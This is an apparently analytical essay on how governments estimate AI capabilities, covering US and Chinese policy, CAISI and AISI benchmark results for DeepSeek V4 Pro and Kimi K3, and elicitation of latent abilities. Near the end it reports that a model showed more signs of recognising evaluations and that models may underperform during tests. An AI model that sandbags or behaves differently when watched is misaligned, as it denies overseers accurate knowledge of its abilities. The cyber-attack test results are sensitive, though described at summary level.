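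In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise says the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The newsletter post *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains how a voluntary scheme could become compulsory in practice. The threshold is classified, so a company must take part to learn whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose the "trusted partners" who get early access, so taking part is commercially valuable.

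Other critics think the order demands too little. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, faults it for leaving the framework optional, and an article in War on the Rocks calls for the kind of licensing body the order was written to avoid. The June withdrawal does not settle the dispute, since it happened before the framework existed and under a different legal power. It did show companies that the government can take a model off the market without a licensing law, which makes refusing to cooperate look risky. Whether the framework works like a licence depends mainly on what happens to a company that declines to take part, and outsiders cannot judge that while the text is secret.

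The more important limit for an estimator is what the government gets to see. If a company has had a model for four months before releasing it, a 30-day preview leaves officials unaware of it for the first three. The benchmark concerns cyberattacks, so it may reveal little about a model's value for research or military planning. A preview before release also would not cover models that a company never intends to release, unless the secret framework goes further than the public order.

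A separate accord in late September did not clearly fill this gap. Six AI companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an invitation to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

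### OpenAI's loss data

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI showed how much can change inside a company before outsiders find out. It published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Repeating this for every word or piece of a word in a long text gives

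loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of predictions and each p is the probability the model gave to what actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on its own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability the models gave to the right answer rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent a year after it. Outsiders learned of the change nine months after it began.

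They could easily have missed it in the usual test scores. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that, according to a METR research note of 5 December, two capability indexes, including Epoch AI's, show no such break. The note suggests, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

The indexes may also show no break because the change matters less than it seems. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. In Mowshowitz's reading, pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and nearly all of OpenAI's progress came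 from later training. An analyst with only the loss data would have thought the company was making no progress. The test text was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a dissent on the forum LessWrong, argues that public information largely explains the jump. People in the industry knew that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model due around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems and used its accumulated ideas and chips all at once. That may well be right, but gw wrote the explanation after seeing the jump. Someone with the same facts in March could have guessed that progress would speed up, but could hardly have guessed that it would do so by a factor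 of seven.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post that released OpenAI's curve, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that the data shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. OpenAI accepted this because it wants developers to agree on shared safety limits. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, and Kaplan (2026) remarks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share such data. Chinese analysts can now read both curves, while American analysts still have to estimate pretraining progress at Chinese companies from the models those companies release.

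Even access to a laboratory may not give a clear answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR saw confidential material and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

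### What Beijing sees of Chinese companies

A government can read users' conversations with an AI model without knowing what the developer's unreleased models can do. Americans often assume that the Chinese government knows everything Chinese companies do. Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, told The Cipher Brief that "China is in charge of this" and that the government can see what people type into DeepSeek and what comes back.

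The Chinese government has the power to find out. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work. Rules from 2023 also require companies to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms before publicly offering AI services that could influence opinion. Those rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so routine registration has much the same gap as the American preview. Officials could ask about the exempt models, but they may have other priorities. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers mainly want to spread AI through the economy, while DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI. A government focused on adoption may not know how close a laboratory is to its next big advance.

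The Soviet Union also had competing developers. Sergei Korolev's design bureau built the first Soviet ICBM, and Mikhail Yangel's built the smaller one that replaced it. By the late 1960s Yangel and a third designer, Vladimir Chelomei, were promoting rival missiles so fiercely that the leadership approved both, which American analysts later called the SS-17 and SS-19. Because of this competition, anyone who assumed that each new Soviet missile was part of a single plan could be misled.

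But these bureaus competed for one customer, the state. They needed its money, its factories and one of its test ranges, so the government knew about every missile that had flown. A Chinese company that already has chips can start a training run without any of these, and it competes mainly for users. The Chinese government might sometimes learn how good a new model is at about the same time as everyone else.

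If private companies know more than their government about the AI they develop, intelligence agencies would have to look for sources in different places. Oleg Penkovskiy, the colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, could report on Soviet missiles because the Soviet state knew how many it had. A spy in a Chinese ministry might know the government's plans for AI but very little about Alibaba's best model. An engineer at the company would be a better source, but there are dozens of companies to cover.

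### What would settle the question

Company ownership makes estimating easier if what companies advertise is a reliable guide to what they have. The most useful evidence would be the date on which each model first reached its final test scores, which developers could lodge with a trusted third party and publish a year later. Those dates would show how long each model was held before release. If the difference between American and Chinese delays stayed within a month or two, analysts could rely on the lag between the two countries' released models, but if it swung by six months, even a carefully measured lag would be a poor guide.

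Agencies could also test whether public sources are enough to identify the right companies. Twice a year, analysts using only those sources could list the ten Chinese companies most likely to produce the country's next leading model. If the company that produced it was nearly always on the list, the surprise over DeepSeek came from inattention, which better staffing could correct. If it was repeatedly an unlisted company like Meituan, the number of developers would be a real obstacle. Declassifying what the agencies wrote about DeepSeek before December 2024 would also show whether the agencies failed to notice the company or officials overlooked their warning.

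Isolating the effect of private ownership would require a comparison. The closest one available is probably within China, between the models that companies sell and the AI systems that the armed forces develop for themselves. An intelligence agency could compare its past errors in assessing the two. If it did no better on the companies' models, their advertising would have helped its analysts less than it seems to.

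## Open papers and open weights: what testing a rival's released model shows

A company's released model may not be its best, but analysts can learn far more about it than they could about a Soviet missile. American stations could only record Soviet test flights from a distance, and analysts could not have a flight repeated with a heavier warhead. An analyst who downloads a model can run the same test a thousand times, change the instructions, give the model more time, or train it further to see how quickly it learns a new skill.

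Downloading a model also lets analysts test it in private. If they tested it through the company's website, the company would see the test and could train its next model on it. Japan returned Belenko's MiG-25 to the Soviet Union, but a company can't take back a downloaded model, so an agency can keep it and test it again when someone invents a better test.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

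DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. CAISI ran it that month on cloud-based chips, using nine benchmarks in five domains, and published the results on 1 May. Two of the benchmarks were held out, meaning their questions stay private so that developers cannot have trained their models on them. One was a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which a few outside parties may have seen. The other was PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model rewrites a software tool in a different programming language.

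| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (held out) | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
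| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall score | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The overall scores come from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions, and assumes that

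p = σ(θ − δ)

The probability p that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If θ equals δ, the model has an even chance. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a given advantage in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

CAISI reports capability on a scale where every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than V4 Pro, which multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5 has odds of about 12.5 to 1 and should succeed about 93 percent of the time. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 58 percent of the time.

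CAISI estimated the gap in months by comparing V4 Pro with older American models. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. Over those months the best American score rose by roughly 55 points a month. At that rate, the margin CAISI gives for V4 Pro's score, 28 points either way, changes the estimated gap by only about two weeks, much less than the choice of benchmarks does.

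### Two months or eight

CAISI also looked at DeepSeek's own published benchmark results, on which V4 Pro seemed about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. That two-month gap is CAISI's reading of the data. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives a larger gap, placing the model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the leading models in reasoning. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the Council on Foreign Relations considers DeepSeek's estimate broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months.

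Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested V4 Pro separately and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks in hacking and related skills, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4 Pro and was not the best American model at such work even when new.

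| Evidence about V4 Pro | Months behind |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's published benchmarks, as CAISI reads them | about 2 |
| DeepSeek's own judgment of its reasoning | 3 to 6 |
| DeepSeek's private coding test | about 5 |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | 5 |
| AISI's simulated network attack | more than 7 |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | about 8 |

The private coding test had 30 tasks from the daily work of DeepSeek's engineers. V4 Pro solved 67 percent and Opus 4.5 solved 70 percent, a difference of one task. So even DeepSeek's evidence suggests a longer lag when the questions are not public.

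Public benchmarks can overstate a model's ability because their questions end up in training data, sometimes by accident. Developers also choose which results to publish. CAISI's results only partly support these concerns. V4 Pro came within five points of Opus 4.6, or beat it, on six benchmarks, all of them public. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the other three, but one of those, CTF-Archive-Diamond, uses challenges from a public platform, so leaked questions cannot fully explain the uneven results.

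An older test, CAISI's late 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, supports the same conclusion. The model slightly outscored GPT-5 on the SMT mathematics contest, 93.1 percent to 91.8, but scored 40 percent on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, against GPT-5's 73.5. Chinese models may simply have been weaker at hacking than at mathematics.

### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces controls on chip exports to China, so readers have reason to ask whether its results favour American models. As precautions, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It also repeated DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond test to check that it had installed the model correctly, and got 90 percent, against DeepSeek's 90.1.

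Committing to tests in advance stops an agency from dropping those whose results it dislikes, but it does not make the choice of tests neutral. CAISI gives each domain equal weight, and the nine benchmarks V4 Pro was tested on include only one in cyber and one in abstract reasoning. Those two would each carry a fifth of the weight and PortBench a tenth, so half the weight would fall on the three benchmarks where V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 badly. Equal weights are a reasonable choice, but a set with more mathematics would have given a shorter lag.

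Testing models under the same conditions can also favor one of them. CAISI used the same agent software and computing limits for every model. On SWE-Bench Verified, V4 Pro scored about 7 points lower in CAISI's test than in DeepSeek's report, while Opus 4.6 scored only about 2 points lower. CAISI's setup may have suited the American model better.

A more technical objection is that the formula gives each model a single capability, θ, so GPT-5.5's advantage over V4 Pro should multiply the odds by 12.5 on every task. Yet the two models tied on one mathematics contest and were only five points apart on FrontierScience. The 93 percent figure is best read as an average over fields where the true gap ranges from almost nothing to very large, so an official worried about one field should look at the results for that field.

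*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) raises the broader concern that AI benchmark data often departs from the kind of data item response theory assumes. Thousands of unrelated pupils may sit a school exam, whereas CAISI had 35 models, some closely related. Simple averages are not obviously better, though. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), a simulation study, finds that they can be badly wrong when models have taken different tests of unequal difficulty. Item response theory can also expose odd results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains that a strong model should usually pass easy questions, so one that fails them while passing much harder ones deserves a closer look. Memorised answers could produce that pattern.

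Two weaknesses are harder for outsiders to check. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from a subset of the 285 challenges, and nobody else can rerun PortBench while its questions are secret. But anyone can download V4 Pro, so a European or Chinese laboratory could write its own private programming test and see whether the lag is again about eight months.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of the model on 23 July. They tested only cyber skills, and K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run.

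ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at such tasks in June. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker take over the target. The best models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

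The agencies also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 reached step 17 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. CAISI and AISI switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, while K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it.

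One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 45 percent. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights, so other testers can now make a hundred more attempts and narrow the range.

The price of an attempt may be as informative as the success rate. AISI calculated that one long attempt on this network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, but this would help only if each attempt had some chance of success. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders and was built with a way in. Even so, the agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once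 somebody gave it access.

### What Chinese papers reveal

Soviet bomb scientists published almost nothing useful in the 1940s, but Chinese AI companies publish a great deal. DeepSeek's report on V4 runs to more than 50 pages and states that V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, of which it uses 49 billion at a time, and that DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb then gives the size of the main training run:

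6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations

This leaves out the later stages of training. The report also contains admissions that a company would be unlikely to put in an advertisement. DeepSeek writes that it does not fully understand why two of its methods for stabilizing training work, and that it is working on models that handle more than text.

Papers can also give early warning. In February 2024 DeepSeek published a training method called group relative policy optimization, which it used to train R1 and still uses in V4. An analyst who read the paper then could have learned about a main part of R1's training 11 months before the model alarmed investors. Recognizing the method's importance would have been hard, because researchers propose new training methods all the time and most have little effect.

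No analyst can read everything, so an agency would have to organise the work. The US government did something similar in 1957, when it set up the Joint Publications Research Service to translate foreign journals and newspapers in bulk. Suppose Chinese researchers publish 2,000 relevant papers a month and an analyst can read four a day with care. About 25 analysts could cover them all, a small office by the standards of satellite intelligence, and AI models could do much of the sorting. Patient reading can reveal a lot, as Reuters' investigation of distillation shows, but the office would also need engineers to try the most promising methods on small models, because a paper's authors choose what to report.

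When researchers publish regularly, outsiders can also notice when they stop. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that Western journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb. If a Chinese laboratory that usually describes its training methods stopped doing so, an intelligence agency could draw a similar inference, although a company may also stop publishing to protect a commercial advantage.

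### China's draft export controls

Beijing could cut off much of this access. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that Chinese officials began holding private talks in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to the country's best models. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. In July, Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) named Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu among the companies regulators were consulting.

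The published draft was milder than the strictest of these options. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until 15 November. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A ministry spokesman told Xinhua, the state news agency, that companies wanting to release AI technology openly would get nearly automatic licences. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps and websites.

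*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No escape: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"; 荣, 2026) describes which large models would fall under the controls. A model qualifies if its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, if it has at least 2 trillion weights, or if it ranks among the world's ten best. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the threshold for weights. The open versions of the first two are exempt, but ERNIE 5.0 would be covered because it is closed. V4 Pro has too few weights to qualify, and its training run, as calculated above, used about a tenth of the computing threshold. It ranks in the top ten, but it would be exempt because its weights are already public.

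The exemption covers what companies have already released. A new model is not yet in the public domain, so a company would need a licence before publishing one above the thresholds. Until the final rules take effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by 22 October, six days after the draft appeared, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) describes another Chinese release from the same week. So the draft did not stop open releases, but it would let officials delay or refuse one without changing the law again.

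The draft's thresholds suggest what Chinese officials regard as advanced. For AI agents, it lists planning systems that can split a job into at least 20 subtasks and complete at least 90 percent of them, and groups of at least 60 agents working together. The ministries would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code and restrict AI that helps find flaws in software. It is reasonable to infer that Beijing thinks Chinese developers have such technology, or soon will.

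Companies may also close their models without a government order. Baidu released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in 2025 but kept ERNIE 5.0 closed. Gradient Flow does not expect Chinese open models to disappear, but advises against assuming that every future release will be open. In autumn 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu were still publishing weights, so Baidu's choice was not yet a general trend.

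If more companies followed Baidu, analysts could still buy access to the models and run many of the same benchmarks. They could no longer train a model further, remove its safeguards or hide their questions from the company, which could also close their accounts. They would keep the models they had already downloaded, but if progress continued at its recent pace, those would be far behind the newest models within about a year.

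### Predicting a model from its paper

An agency can find out now how much accuracy its estimates would lose if Chinese companies stopped releasing weights. Each time a Chinese company publishes a model and a paper together, analysts could read the paper first, write down the scores they expect on held-out benchmarks, and then download the model and test it. After a dozen releases, they would know how large their errors are when they work from papers alone. If their estimates were usually within a month or two of the lag measured by testing, losing open weights would make them only somewhat less accurate. If they were often wrong by six months, American estimates would depend heavily on a practice that Chinese companies or officials could end at any time.

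Analysts could compare open Chinese models with closed ones such as ERNIE 5.0 to check whether the open models are still a good guide to the best that Chinese companies sell. If the closed models led by a month or less, the gap would matter little, but if their lead grew from one release to the next, the open models would be becoming less representative. Once China's final rules are in force, licence dates would be a third kind of evidence, if companies disclose them. Approvals within days would mean that the rules work as the ministry describes. If models that are good at finding software flaws faced long delays while the rest were approved quickly, outsiders would be losing sight of the capability they most need to measure.

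## Hidden capability: why results depend on how a model is tested

An analyst who downloads a rival's model has the complete product but no list of what it can do. The file holds billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the model could break into a bank's network or design a better battery. The analyst has to give the model tasks and see how it performs. The results depend on both the weights and how skilfully the analyst sets up the tasks, so two competent testers can report very different abilities for the same model.

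This is why elicitation matters so much. Whatever testers fail to bring out, and no user has stumbled on, remains latent.

### Five ways to get more from the same weights

The simplest way to get a better result from a model is to change the instructions. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems, and an OpenAI model's score on one set rose from about 18 percent to about 79. Current models reason at length without the reminder, but they can still give up too early. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers asked Claude Mythos Preview for a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first the model reported that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem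 is impossible and so don't try. Anyone who had accepted the first answer would have recorded the task as beyond the model, but after a few more prompts it found a way to make the best attack of its type 200 to 800 times faster.

A tester can also improve the harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software around a model. The harness determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests. A model that can run code can check its own calculations, and one that keeps good notes can work on a problem for days.

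Repeated attempts help too. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model can carry out a certain cyberattack one time in a hundred. A tester who makes ten attempts has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it succeed, so the tester will probably report that the model can't do it. An attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Ten failures in a row are weak evidence of inability, because even a model with a true success rate of 26 percent would fail all ten attempts about one time in 20.

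Testers also have to limit how much computing each attempt can use. The UK AISI / CAISI test of Kimi K3 on a simulated company network limited each attempt to 100 million tokens. That was reasonable for comparing models, but a determined government could use more. In the AES work, Claude produced about a billion tokens.

Finally, anyone who has the weights can change them, usually by training the model further on examples of the task. This can add new skills or bring out existing ones, and it is often hard to tell which has happened. One experiment in 2026 seemed to uncover a great deal of hidden ability. GPT-6 Astra edited about 130,000 of the 800 million weights (0.016 percent) in a small Qwen model, and the Qwen model's score on a 500-question mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

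But Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) points out that the unedited model repeated itself until it ran out of room on 93 percent of the problems. With its long reasoning mode off, as it is by default, the same model scores 44 to 52 percent without the edit. The edit had mostly fixed a fault that the right setting avoids. On a small Google model that rarely had this fault, similar edits raised the score by less than one point. A large gain from elicitation can therefore mean that the first test was bad.

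The tester still has to mark the answers correctly. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts audited six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. The experts concluded that these flaws made frontier models look substantially worse at physics than they are. They removed faulty questions from some benchmarks, so the old and new scores are not strictly comparable, but the old scores were clearly too low.

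Results can depend even on how a tester accesses the model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns that scores from a developer's programming interface may not hold for that developer's chatbot.

### ARC-AGI-3 with two kinds of software

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. Frontier models did very badly when the test appeared in March 2026.

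*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how two of the company's staff investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8 percent. The score puzzled them because the same model had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. They examined its attempts and found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters.

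OpenAI's staff changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised a long history instead of losing the start of it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about a sixth as much output. The staff estimate that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, has since found the same effect. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it gives results for both the standard harness and one that uses the developer's own memory features. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures for two later models.

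| Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was the first model to reach 100 percent. Its weights were the same in both tests, so the 30-point difference came entirely from the software around them.

The choice of harness also changes the measured gap between competing models. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points on the standard harness and by 2.5 points on the adapted ones. Part of that narrowing is inevitable because no model can score above 100 percent, but an official who saw only the standard result would still think Gemini was much worse at these games than it is. An analyst comparing an American model with a Chinese one could likewise find a large lead or almost none, depending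 on the harness.

A tester can't always correct a poor setup by spending more. When ARC Prize raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum with the standard harness, the score rose from 17.5 to 62.7 percent. With the adapted harness, which gave the model a better way of remembering, it already scored 98 percent on low effort, so raising the effort made almost no difference. The best adapted run also cost less than the best standard one, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

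ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the standard harness. It tests every model under the same minimal conditions, so a high score depends less on the developer's software. The adapted harness shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. An intelligence agency will usually care more about the adapted result, because a rival will run its own models with its own software. The same concern applies to CAISI's uniform agent software.

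Outsiders can sometimes get as much capability out of a model as its developer can. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, whose listed score was 30.16 percent, reached 99.95 percent with the company's harness. The company was advertising its own product, and the comparison is fair only if both scores come from the same games, since anyone can practise on the public ones. But if the result holds up, the company more than tripled the score of a model it had not trained.

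### The attack on HAWK

In the ARC games the tester at least knew what to look for. With HAWK, the capability was one that nobody had tested.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. An international team designed it to withstand attacks from future quantum computers. The team included researchers from Leiden University, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

 

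HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that roughly halves HAWK's effective key length. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier research had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could exploit it, but had left open whether anyone could find one in HAWK's. The model found one, which cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and nobody was yet using HAWK to protect real messages.

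The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. He or she mostly gave advice on organising the work. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, with mathematical software and access to published papers. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and found that it worked. With a single copy or a smaller budget, the researcher might well have concluded that the model could not break HAWK.

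The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), stresses that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Green also notes that too few people study problems of this kind to be certain that no good attacks remain. Comparing the reviewers' two years with the model's 60 hours probably overstates the model's advantage, because the reviewers were not working only on HAWK. But whether the model was inventive or just thorough matters little to an estimator, because a rival with the same model could have found the same weakness and kept it secret.

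A tester also has to recognise when a model has succeeded. Anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weakened version of the scheme and see within hours that it works, but the AES result took the model a week to find and two researchers nearly a month to check. Green warns that models are much better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones. An agency without the right experts could therefore accept a false result or dismiss a real one.

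### The best a model can do and what it does reliably

Elicitation tries to bring out a model's best performance, which can be far better than its usual performance. GPT-6.2 Astra is an example. 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026) reports its perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and complaints from early testers, including one about a trial that ran seven days without progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds the model highly useful to people who know how to draw out its intelligence, but says it often misjudges what the user wants.

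The figure an intelligence agency needs depends on how an adversary would use the model. Someone looking for a flaw in an enemy's software can fail a thousand times and needs to succeed only once, so the model's best performance matters most. A commander who lets a model direct supplies or identify targets needs it to work nearly every time. An estimate that gives only the best result will exaggerate the threat from these military uses, while one that gives only the average will understate the threat from software attacks.

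### What a perfect spy could not report

Intelligence analysts distinguish secrets, which someone knows and a spy could steal, from mysteries, whose answers nobody knows. Joseph Nye, who chaired the National Intelligence Council in the early 1990s, gave the number of Soviet SS-18 missiles as an example of a secret. His example of a mystery was whether President Boris Yeltsin would be able to control Russian inflation a year later, which Yeltsin himself did not know.

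The size of the Soviet missile force in 1961 was a secret. Khrushchev knew he was bluffing, and Penkovskiy could report it. The test scores of an unreleased Chinese model are also secret, but what that model could do with a better harness, or on a task nobody has tried, is a mystery even to its developer. A spy at OpenAI in July 2026 could have reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and that the staff were puzzled. A spy who copied every document at Anthropic just before its researcher turned to HAWK would have found no attack on HAWK.

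Latent capability is an unusual mystery, however, because a model's weights already determine what it can do in a given setup, whereas Russian inflation depended on events that had not yet happened. Anyone who has the weights can investigate. An American agency that tested Kimi K3 for long enough might learn things about it that Moonshot did not know. For open-weight models, a government may gain more by paying for another month of testing than by recruiting another spy. For closed models, it can test only what the developer sells.

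Free access to the model does not solve the problem either. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how countries could evaluate each other's models under a treaty. They name three main difficulties: confirming that the tester has the right model, protecting both sides' secrets during the test, and designing tests that work. An agency that downloads an open-weight model avoids most of the first two. But they judged the science of evaluation to be at an early stage, so designing good tests could remain difficult even after engineers had solved the other two problems.

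A properly checked test result is a lower bound on a model's ability, and how close it comes to the true level depends on the tester's effort. "The model cannot do this" means that certain people, with a certain harness and budget, did not get it to. Models may also perform below their ability during a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did.

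American analysts had similar trouble ruling out unseen missiles until satellites covered nearly all the places where missiles could be. But nobody can test a model on every task that someone might give it.

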